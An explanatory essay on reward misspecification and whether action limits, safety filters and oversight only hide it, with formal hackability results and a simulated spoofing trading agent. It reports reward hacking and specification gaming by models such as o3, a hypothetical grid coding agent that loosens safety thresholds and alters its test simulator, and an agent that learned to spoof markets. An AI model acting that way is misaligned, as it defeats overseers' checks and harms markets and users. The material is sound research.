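# Do Action Limits and Human Oversight Hide Reward Misspecification in Deployed Agents?

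## Reward misspecification and the restrictions placed on deployed agents

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards behaviour that gets more reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces this number, and the rule seldom matches what its author wants in every situation. Researchers call the mismatch reward misspecification when it is large enough that some behaviour gets more reward than behaviour the author would prefer.

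Agents that trade securities or move robots rarely operate without restrictions. Their operators cap what they may hold, limit where they may go, install ways to stop them, and sometimes have a person approve each step. An agent under such limits may behave well for years even if its reward is wrong. It is not obvious whether the limits have solved the problem or only hidden it.

### A trading agent and a warehouse robot

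Suppose a small fund lets an agent trade the shares of one company. Every minute the agent observes recent prices and its own holding, and then buys, sells or waits. The orders it is able to send make up its action space. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an order in each situation, and the rule can include chance (wait seven times in ten, buy three times in ten). Training changes the policy so that total reward goes up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write that total, for a policy π and a reward function R, as

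$$J(\pi,R)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step t, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. The discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value when γ is 0.9, and about 95 percent when γ is 0.999. The discount therefore helps to set the agent's horizon, which is how long it acts and collects a score without a reset or review.

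The fund's true objective, whether or not anyone has written it down, is to earn money it can eventually pay out, legally and without much risk of ruin. The programmer instead rewarded the agent for the daily change in the value of the account, with each share valued at the day's last traded price. This is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective. On an ordinary day the two move together. But an agent with a large holding can buy aggressively in the final minute, push up the closing price, and so raise the recorded value of every share it already has. The fund has then overpaid for the new shares and may have broken the law on market manipulation. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true objective, as this does, is called reward hacking.

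The warehouse robot has the simpler job of taking items off a shelf and dropping them, undamaged, into the right bin. Its action space consists of arm and wheel movements. Its proxy reward is one point each time something interrupts a light beam across the mouth of the bin. A gripper that waves back and forth through the beam scores at least as well as one that delivers goods. One example of reward hacking in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task.

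Both proxies are understandable choices. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture some range of normal behaviour and pick a score that tracks the objective within it. They accordingly define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true one over the situations and actions that some "base policy" visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. A human picker breaks the beam about once per item, so the beam count is an excellent proxy when humans do the picking. But human pickers do not stand at the bin waving, so the correlation does not show whether the count tracks the objective when an agent does.

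### Three kinds of proxy error

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort wrong rewards into three kinds, which they illustrate with road traffic.

In misweighting, the proxy reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which cuts emissions, but its reward gives gentle acceleration too little weight. A fund would make the same mistake if it subtracted a risk penalty from its agent's profits but set the penalty too low.

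In an ontological error, the proxy measures a different concept from the one that matters, such as average vehicle speed instead of commute time. The robot's light beam is another example. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a third, from a block-stacking experiment. The researchers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which was much easier than stacking it.

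Scope errors arise when the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets. A trading reward calculated at the end of each day omits losses that occur the next quarter.

How much a restriction helps depends on the kind of reward error. If the warehouse robot loses points for breakages only in its own aisle, a fence that keeps it in that aisle solves the problem completely, because the robot can no longer break anything elsewhere. A fence around the bin would not help with the light beam, because the robot has to reach the bin to do its job.

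### Reward error, learned exploit and visible harm

People who say that an agent "has a reward problem" may mean any of three things. The first is a reward error, a flaw in the scoring rule that exists before training begins. The second is a learned exploit, a tendency to hack the reward that the policy has acquired, whether or not the agent can act on it. The third is visible harm, such as empty bins or an overvalued account, that someone is in a position to notice.

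A misspecified reward does not always lead to an exploit. Pan and colleagues built nine wrong rewards for simulated tasks ranging from traffic control to epidemic policy, and only five led to a policy that did badly on the true objective. One reason is that a weak learner may never find the exploit; Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poorer algorithm can end up closer to the intended behaviour than a very good one. Whether an exploit appears also depends on the environment. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. The scoring rule would have been just as wrong on a track without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places, but Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, judge that the agent would probably not have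 learned this behaviour there.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on a proxy and training on the true reward produce similar policies when the two rewards differ only on outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produces. This is because, in the class of policies analysed, each output influences training in proportion to its current probability. The proof covers a simple setting with a single decision and exact gradients. It also requires the starting probability of those outputs to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a guarantee for a short run does not extend to a much longer one.

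It can also be wrong to infer a reward error from harm. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a classroom tool in which an agent moves around a grid with pits in it. When the reward for falling into a pit was +20, well above the threshold of about 7.8 at which pit-seeking becomes the best strategy, the agent learned to head for the nearest pit in all ten runs. The reward error caused the behaviour in those runs. But the same behaviour had appeared earlier under a reward that did not make it optimal, and the paper reports initially misreading it as reward hacking. Only calculating the best policy under each reward distinguished the two cases.

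The claim that a restriction prevents misspecification can therefore mean three things. It can mean that the proxy and the true objective no longer disagree about any behaviour still open to the agent, since a restriction does not change the reward function itself. It can mean that the agent never learned to exploit the reward error, which a limit added after training cannot have caused. Or it can mean only that no visible harm has occurred, which is the weakest of the three claims and the easiest to check.

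Masking occurs when a restriction keeps an existing reward error from causing visible harm. The agent may or may not have learned to exploit the error. If the restriction is removed, an agent that has learned the exploit can use it immediately, while one that hasn't may behave as before until it learns the exploit through further training with the wider action space.

### Four restrictions, during training or after it

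A restriction is any limit, block, stop or approval step between an agent's choice and its effect on the world. Four restrictions matter most for trading agents, robots and software assistants.

A position limit caps how much of an asset an agent may hold. Under a tight limit, the fund's agent never owns enough shares to profit from nudging the closing price. A restricted workspace keeps a robot inside a given region, using either a physical barrier or software that stops the arm at a boundary. A kill switch halts the agent entirely, either when a person triggers it or automatically when a measure such as the day's losses crosses a threshold. A human approval requirement holds each proposed action until a person accepts it. Much of the experimental work concerns a more general device, the shield or safety filter, which is software that blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated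 safety rule.

Any of these restrictions can be present during training or added only at deployment. Adding one at deployment leaves any exploit the policy has already learned in place, and the agent may keep attempting the blocked actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites studies of control systems in which a policy unaware of its filter could repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. If the restriction is present during training, blocked actions never earn reward, so the agent cannot learn an exploit that depends on them. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this by training robot policies with the same filter they will later run with, so that they learn strategies that avoid triggering it.

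Training an agent with its safety filter on is often the better arrangement, but the resulting good behaviour comes from the policy and the filter together. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) notes that a policy trained this way does not have the filter's guarantee on its own, so the filter has to stay on at deployment. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it.

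Behaviour under a training-time limit can be a very poor guide to behaviour without one. Two experiments show this, although neither was designed to study wrong rewards. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents with a filter that removed every invalid move, such as opening a door where there is none. (This is called action masking, which is unrelated to the masking of a reward error.) Their strongest agent trained this way scored 45.6 with the filter and −0.9 without it. On an easier task, near-perfect scores of between 0.9 and 1.0 fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 without the filter. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) lifted a training limit that had reset the task whenever the agent stepped outside a permitted set of actions. The agent trained without the limit scored slightly higher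 than one confined to the set, and took only 0.05 percent of its actions from inside it.

Such a limit can also hide options from the researchers. Simulated walking robots usually train with a cut-off that restarts the trial when the torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe a team that removed this cut-off while searching for varied gaits. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along the ground with its hips, its feet hardly touching the floor. The team had assumed that moving without foot contact was impossible.

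### When the reward is not public

The fund can read the reward in its own code, but outsiders usually cannot do the same for agents built on language models. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and then with reinforcement learning, and they seldom publish the rewards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that they had become less transparent overall, with the average score falling from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

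Outside testers can still observe a model's tendency to game a task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, gamed the scoring of one research-engineering task in every run METR generated. But that scoring was part of the test, and METR could not look up which reward in o3's training led to the behaviour, if any single one did. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) reserve the term "reward hacking" for training and call the deployed behaviour "specification gaming". They study the deployed behaviour directly because the ultimate goal is for models to behave as intended in use. They compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the rate of gaming rose in every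 pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. This is decent evidence that the training as a whole increased gaming, but it does not identify a faulty reward.

A developer with access to its own records can trace a habit to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' harmless habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to one reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had selected the personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress these mentions. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back. The instruction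 is not quite a restriction in the sense above, because it acts on the model's choice, but the case has all the parts of masking: a reward error, a learned habit, and an output that looks clean.

### Two readings of a quiet record

Say the fund's agent has traded for three years under a tight position limit and nothing has gone wrong. The reward may be good enough for the task as restricted, since the limit is part of the job and an error that concerns only trades the agent cannot make does no harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader argument for trusting such records in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less critical ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail those early tests. They accept that optimising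 a single objective over a long horizon is notorious for going wrong, but they expect agents built that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

The other reading is that the fault is there and nobody has seen it. Account value was a good proxy for ordinary trading, and the limit kept the agent to ordinary trading, so the record would look much the same whether the reward was right or wrong. In an invented example, the reward is initially as likely to be right as wrong, and a right reward never causes trouble. If a wrong reward would cause visible trouble within three years with probability 0.8, three years without visible trouble raise the probability that the reward is right from 50 to about 83 percent. If the position limit cuts that 0.8 to 0.01, the same record raises it only to 50.3 percent.

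So the argument from early tests is only as strong as the agent's opportunity to use the exploit during those tests. The favourable reading would depend less on the test record if the fund could show directly that the limit removes the harmful trades. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that constraints can stop an agent with a flawed reward from misbehaving, but shift the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints. The fund would have to know which trades the limit rules out, and whether account value and the true objective still diverge on any of the remaining trades.

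## When removing actions makes a wrong reward harmless

In a real market, it is hard to tell whether a proxy is still wrong about the trades a limit allows. A small example gives an exact answer, which depends on whether the limit removes the harmful trades or only rations them.

Suppose the agent faces the same decision every day and has three actions. It can wait (a), make an ordinary trade (b), or make a large last-minute purchase that pushes up the closing price (c).

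| Action | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| a: wait | 0 | 0 |
| b: ordinary trade | 1 | 1 |
| c: push up the closing price | −5 | 3 |

The proxy is right about a and b and badly wrong about c. A policy in this example assigns a probability to each of the three actions, and its value under either reward is the probability-weighted average of the action values. An agent that maximises the proxy always picks c, which has a proxy value of 3 but a true value of −5. That is 6 less than the fund would get from b.

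### What it means for two rewards to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

$$J(\pi,R_1)<J(\pi',R_1)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi,R_2)>J(\pi',R_2)$$

The two rewards rank the policies "always b" and "always c" in opposite orders. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it, so no change of policy within the set can raise one reward while lowering the other.

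This standard is demanding because a single wrongly ranked pair of policies violates it, however unlikely the agent is to adopt either one. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies training will pass through or where it will stop.

One of their examples is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, which is truly worth twice as much. If the robot can clean at most one room per run, it can no longer choose the bedroom and kitchen together, and the attic-only proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one.

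But this works only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose it can toss a coin to decide between cleaning the attic and cleaning nothing. That policy has a value of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the bedroom has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the two rewards are hackable again.

Theorem 1 of the same paper shows why random choice makes such a difference. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. The theorem states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it must be equivalent on it. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy and all its near neighbours, so that one can nudge the probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. This is true of the set of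 all policies, the set of policies within some margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies if one ignores bad policies or very random ones.

Theorem 2 covers finite sets of policies, such as the robot's options when it never randomises. For any true reward on such a set, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. "Always a", "always b" and an even mixture of the two lie on one line. Any reward rises steadily along it, falls steadily or stays flat, so two non-trivial rewards must rank the three policies identically or in exact reverse. The correction is minor and does not change the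 original conclusions. The 2026 paper also derives Theorem 1 from a more general result that covers errors in an agent's model of its environment as well as in its reward.

### Deleting the harmful action

Removing c leaves the trading agent with waiting, the ordinary trade, and every random mixture of the two. A policy that trades with probability p is worth p under both rewards, so the two rewards are equal for every policy the agent can still follow. The reward function still assigns 3 to c, but this would now be harmless even if the true value of c were −5,000.

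An agent with only two actions left can still mix them in infinitely many ways, so deleting actions doesn't put it in the easier, finite case. The shorter list of actions is in effect a new environment with its own set of all policies, and Theorem 1 applies to that set just as it did to the old one. The proxy and the true reward have to agree on every remaining mixture, not just on every remaining action.

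Suppose the fund adds another trade, d, with a true value of 1.25 and a proxy value of 2.5. Both rewards rank a below b and b below d, but they are still hackable because a policy that picks d 60 percent of the time and otherwise waits has a true value of 0.75, which is lower than b's, and a proxy value of 1.5, which is higher than b's.

The 60 percent comes from the simplest version of the proof, which finds the mixture of the best action (d) and the worst (a) that is worth exactly as much as b. That mixture is 80 percent d under the true reward and 40 percent d under the proxy. Any mixture between these figures is worse than b under the true reward but better than b under the proxy, and 60 percent is the midpoint. Such mixtures are ruled out only if the two percentages are equal for b and for every other action, which requires the proxy to be the true reward in different units, perhaps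 with a constant added.

The proof is harder with many steps, because an agent that randomises at every step behaves differently from one that picks a plan at random and sticks to it. In a corridor, the first agent wanders back and forth while the second walks to one end. The general proof instead uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation.

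So deleting actions guarantees that no hacking can occur only if the two rewards agree on all the remaining actions and mixtures of them. The fund may not need this guarantee, because with a, b and d available, an agent that fully maximises the proxy always picks d, which is also the best action under the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes more generally that knowing two rewards are hackable does not establish whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. Laidlaw and colleagues call the standard "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves accept that it is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

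The fund could reasonably settle for a weaker requirement, that the best-scoring policy still available is also a good one. It would then need some evidence that training reaches that policy, because an agent that ends training picking d 60 percent of the time scores better than one that always picks b but earns the fund less.

A bigger difficulty is knowing which actions to remove. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Once somebody has identified a trick like this, they can usually rule it out, but there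 are far too many possible tricks to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues are discussing patches to the reward, but a list of forbidden actions has the same weakness. A short list of permitted actions therefore seems better than a long list of forbidden ones, because somebody can compare the two rewards on the permitted actions.

### Capping it instead

Suppose the fund restores the original three actions but caps c at 10 percent of the agent's choices. The proxy values of c and b are still 3 and 1, so the policy with the highest proxy value picks c 10 percent of the time and b otherwise. Its proxy value is 1.2. Its true value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the loss compared with always choosing b falls from 6 to 0.6.

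In general, a cap of k leaves a loss of 6k, so a lower cap reduces the loss, but no cap above zero makes the rewards unhackable. A policy with 50 percent a, 45 percent b and 5 percent c can have all its probabilities changed slightly without breaking the 10 percent cap. The capped set therefore contains an open set, so by Theorem 1 two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable on it only if they are equivalent. The proof shows that they would then be equivalent on the full set of policies too, which means there was no error for the cap to correct.

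The 6 in the formula is the true value of b minus the true value of c, so a cap is reassuring only if somebody knows roughly how bad c is. If c were worth −5,000, the same 10 percent cap would leave a loss of about 500 per decision. The loss recurs with every decision, so even a small average loss can add up to a large total.

Limiting how hard an agent optimises has a similar effect. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is penalised for moving away from a starting policy. Under a mild condition, however little information the proxy may carry about what its designer wants, some proxy and some strength of penalty will produce better results than the best policy chosen with no information.

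The three-action example behaves this way if the starting policy is 50 percent a, 49.9 percent b and 0.1 percent c. The true value of that policy is about 0.49. Light optimisation (a weight of 1 on the proxy relative to the penalty) mostly moves probability from a to b and raises the true value to about 0.67. A weight of 3 moves much of the probability to c, and the true value falls to about −1.6. The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but the designer can't use it to find that setting without knowing the true reward.

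### When a restriction exposes an error

A restriction can also make things worse. If the proxy values of a, b and c change to 0, 4 and 3 while the true values stay at 0, 1 and −5, the proxy is still wrong, since it ranks c above waiting. But b is now the best action under both rewards, so an agent that maximises the proxy picks b and the error does no harm.

Suppose a restriction removes b. The agent now picks c, which scores 3 but has a true value of −5, although waiting has a true value of 0. A cap on b does some of the same damage. If the agent may choose b at most 90 percent of the time, it will choose c the other 10 percent, for an average true value of 0.4. Waiting instead of choosing c would raise that to 0.9.

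The two rewards were already hackable before the restriction, because they ranked a and c differently. Removing actions cannot create hackability, since any two policies that remain were also available before. The restriction removed the good action that had kept the agent from taking the bad one.

Something like this could happen to the fund. Suppose its agent earns more from ordinary trading during the day than it would from manipulating the close. The fund then restricts the agent to the last few minutes of the session, when a trader is free to watch it. This removes most of the ordinary profit, and pushing up the closing price may become the agent's best-scoring option. The fund would miss this if it checked only which bad trades the new rule blocks, and not what the agent would do instead.

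### What restricted behaviour reveals about the reward

Under the original proxy with c deleted, the agent always picks b. An outsider who watches it for years to work out its reward will find that values of 0, 1 and 3 fit its behaviour perfectly, as do 0, 1 and −5, or 0, 1 and a million. The problem is identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which parts of a reward several kinds of data leave undetermined. Neither records of behaviour nor human comparisons of complete runs constrain the reward on steps the agent cannot reach, even if the agent randomises enough to try everything it can. Comparisons of short fragments can constrain the reward on some of these steps, because a fragment can start in a situation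 that the agent would never get to by itself. But even these comparisons do not constrain the reward on steps that the environment makes impossible, which include taking c if the block on it is perfectly reliable.

Deletion works for a reason closely related to a result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and their condition lets the rewards differ by any amount on steps that have zero probability. Once c is impossible, its proxy value doesn't affect what the agent does, so an error in that value is harmless and can't be detected from the agent's behaviour.

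*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) gives an example with two actions worth 0 and 2, in which the agent also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. Without a limit, the agent picks the better action 88 percent of the time. If it can pick that action at most 75 percent of the time, it picks it exactly 75 percent of the time, and it would do the same under any reward that makes the action worth at least about 1.1 more than the alternative. An observer can infer that the agent would choose the action more often if it could, but can't tell whether the action's advantage is 2 or 2,000.

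These inferences all assume that the observer knows about the restriction. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when the observer is wrong about which options were available. In its opening example, a robot watches someone buy a pack of peanuts and wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the most extreme case, the observer updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. An auditor who sees the fund's agent pick b every day, and doesn't know that the fund has blocked c, would naturally conclude that the agent's reward ranks b above c, when it actually ranks c above b.

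Changing the available options can recover the missing information. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant, and that no experiment can or needs to tell these apart. Other rewards differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the current environment. An experimenter who can design new environments can eliminate this ambiguity with a fairly small number of them. For the fund, a simulation in which the agent can choose between b and c is enough, because the agent will pick c. But the result assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and an agent trained only without c may not do so when c first becomes available.

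### When a proxy is right for the task as deployed

The fund can still reply that an error about trades its agent cannot make does no harm. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues similarly argue that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary, because ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome. Dharna and colleagues observe that the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify a task, which suggests judging them together.

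There may also be no better option than limiting the agent's actions. Anyone who gives an agent a reward for a narrow task is using it as a proxy for everything else they care about. Skalse and colleagues argue that such a proxy will invariably be hackable if every policy is available. They conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires limiting the possible policies, limiting optimisation, or not optimising rewards at all.

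This reply is correct for the three-action example with c deleted. In a real market, its correctness depends on whether the restriction removes an outcome or only one way of reaching it. If the fund blocks single large purchases, but ten small ones in the last minute move the price just as far, the agent can still produce the same outcome as c. The comparison between the two rewards must also cover such combinations.

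The reply also holds only while the task stays the same. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt paths. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward does not penalise. None of her tests included lava, so penalising it would not have changed the robot's behaviour in them, and she had no reason to notice the omission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a written reward is only evidence about what its designer wants and should be interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They built an agent that does this. It is uncertain about the value of lava and plans cautiously, so it goes around the lava, while an agent that takes the reward literally drives straight through.

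This problem is worse for rewards that a system learns from data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues consider a learned reward that can depend on what happens after an action. If an action has different consequences in deployment than during learning, many kinds of data leave its average reward completely unconstrained. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward inferred from behaviour under constraints is certain to carry over to slightly different environments and any new limits only if the data determine it up to an added constant. The behaviour of the fund's agent can't determine the reward that precisely, because it is compatible with any value of c.

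## Position and order limits on trading agents

Most limits on real trading agents are caps, which restrict how much of a harmful trade an agent can make but don't prevent it. Caps apply mainly to single orders and running totals, while many forms of market manipulation require a sequence of orders that each look normal. A fund that relies on caps has to work out whether they affect manipulation at all and, if so, how much they reduce the profit from it.

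### What the limits measure

The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers and dealers that can send orders straight to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. Their systems must reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold, that has a price or size outside set parameters, or that looks like a duplicate. These checks apply to every order, whether a trader enters it or a program generates it. The rule contains no figures, and staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that each broker picks its thresholds using reasonable business judgment.

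The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires more specific controls. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and two other limits block orders that are unusually large by value or by volume. A message limit stops a firm from submitting, changing or cancelling orders too often. Firms must also count how many times an algorithm has repeated its strategy and disable it after a set number, until a designated staff member turns it back on. For derivatives, firms must limit how large a position they can build up, whether long or short.

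Retail customers now have simpler versions of these limits. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced Agent Controls on 11 November 2026 for customers whose AI agents trade for them. Customers can cap the size of each trade and the total an agent trades in 24 hours, and can set a percentage loss at which trading stops. Coinbase plans to let them control which kinds of product an agent may trade. The payments publication The Paypers gives a $100 cap per order as an example and adds that the limits run on Coinbase's servers, so an agent can't bypass them or change its own permissions. When Coinbase launched the agent service in June, it compared such limits to giving someone a gift card instead of your bank account. The comparison fairly describes the protection against loss, though a gift card doesn't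 control how its holder uses the money.

Nearly all these limits measure amounts, such as dollars, shares or messages, so they can miss spoofing, an illegal form of manipulation that depends on the pattern of orders. A spoofer who owns some shares places buy orders just below the market price, intending to cancel them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. Every order can have an ordinary size and price. The message limit might catch a spoofer who does this constantly, but a single round can take as few as eight messages.

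EU regulators designed pre-trade controls such as these limits to prevent erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could disrupt a market, according to the law firm Linklaters. The regulation deals with manipulation separately, by requiring firms to run automated surveillance of their orders and trades. This surveillance largely works after the event, and the regulation allows alerts to arrive at the start of the next trading day.

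Some controls apply to several orders together. The consultancy Deloitte reports that the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, expects cumulative checks, so that a firm can't get round a size limit by splitting a large order into small ones. Such a check would catch ten small purchases at the close, but only if it covers the type of order used. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists failings it has found at member firms in *Market Access Rule*. Some firms had exempted certain order types from their price controls, including limit-on-close orders, which trade at the closing price.

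### A simulated agent that learned to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes an experiment that separates a limit on amounts from a limit on types of order. It placed a trading agent in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 traded more or less at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 traded whenever the price departed from their estimate. The last ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade. Only these ten reacted to unfilled orders, so they were the natural victims of a spoofer.

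The experimental agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. Its reward was the profit or loss in dollars each time it closed a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The reward did not depend on how the agent made its money. Byrd let the agent buy only a fixed quantity of stock, to be sure that any extra profit came from a better strategy and not a bigger position.

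In the first version, the agent could buy immediately at the available price, sell what it held, or wait. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days, tested it for another ten, and repeated the process ten times. The agent earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on 5 percent of days, with an average loss of $195. A spoofing detector that rates behaviour from 0 to 1 scored it at practically zero.

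The second version had the same reward, market and training process, but it could also place a buy order slightly below the market price, cancel its unfilled orders, or replace them with new ones. This agent learned to spoof. Its average detector score was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a spoofing strategy that Byrd wrote by hand and 0.000 for a handwritten honest one. Its average daily profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997, depending on the size of its orders below the market price. The lowest figure is 58 times what the first agent earned.

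A cap on holdings would not have distinguished between these two agents, since both bought the same fixed quantity of stock. Only one had the extra order types, and withholding them prevented the spoofing completely. A limit that counts unfilled orders as if they had traded would have had some effect, because it would also have capped the passive orders. The EU regulation requires firms to include every order they send in their pre-trade calculations, so such limits exist.

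Capping the size of the passive orders would have reduced the damage but might not have stopped the behaviour. Byrd set this size in advance and tried six values.

| Passive order size (shares) | Agent's average daily profit | Fast traders' average daily result |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | $23,644 | −$118,565 |
| 1,000 | $100,450 | −$293,520 |
| 1,250 | $119,480 | −$499,619 |
| 1,500 | $120,997 | −$546,697 |
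| 2,000 | $96,195 | −$614,292 |
| 2,500 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |

The fast traders lost more with each increase in size, but the agent's profit peaked at 1,500 shares. A firm that cut the size from 2,500 to 1,500 shares would almost double its profit. If it watched only its own account, it would have no reason to suspect that the profit came from spoofing.

The detector's design also shows why pre-trade limits, which mostly examine price and size, do so badly against spoofing. Byrd trained versions of the detector on different features of the orders, using sequences of 20 actions from honest traders and a handwritten spoofer. A version given only the size of each order caught about 8 percent of the spoofing sequences, and adding the price barely helped. A version trained without price or size, but with whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or selling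 side, missed only four sequences out of about 17,000.

The earlier *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models when it would be optimal for an agent to use ready-made actions such as "manipulative buy". Byrd's agent had no such actions and had to build spoofing out of orders and cancellations that honest traders also use, so Byrd's result is much better evidence that an ordinary profit reward can lead to manipulation.

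The experiment is also a clear example of masking. If the owner wanted lawful profit, the reward was equally wrong in both versions, but the first agent's record contained no sign of the error. The first agent had not learned the exploit, but an engineer who gave it the extra actions and resumed training would recreate the conditions of the second version.

### Training with a spoofing detector

Removing passive orders is a blunt solution because honest traders use them too. Byrd therefore trained two more agents with the full set of actions and used the detector to steer them away from spoofing.

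One method changed the reward. When the agent closed a profitable position, Byrd multiplied the profit r by one minus the detector's score Θ for the last 20 actions:

$$r' = r\,(1-\Theta)$$

A $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 therefore counted as $100. The other method left the reward unchanged and altered how the agent chose its actions. Before each choice, the detector scored the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the agent became less likely to choose actions that resembled spoofing.

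| Agent | Detector score | Agent's average daily profit | Fast traders' average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, sell and wait only | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, no detector | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, detector changes the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, detector changes the choice | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

(The profit in the second row is for 2,500-share passive orders, while the score is an average over all six sizes.)

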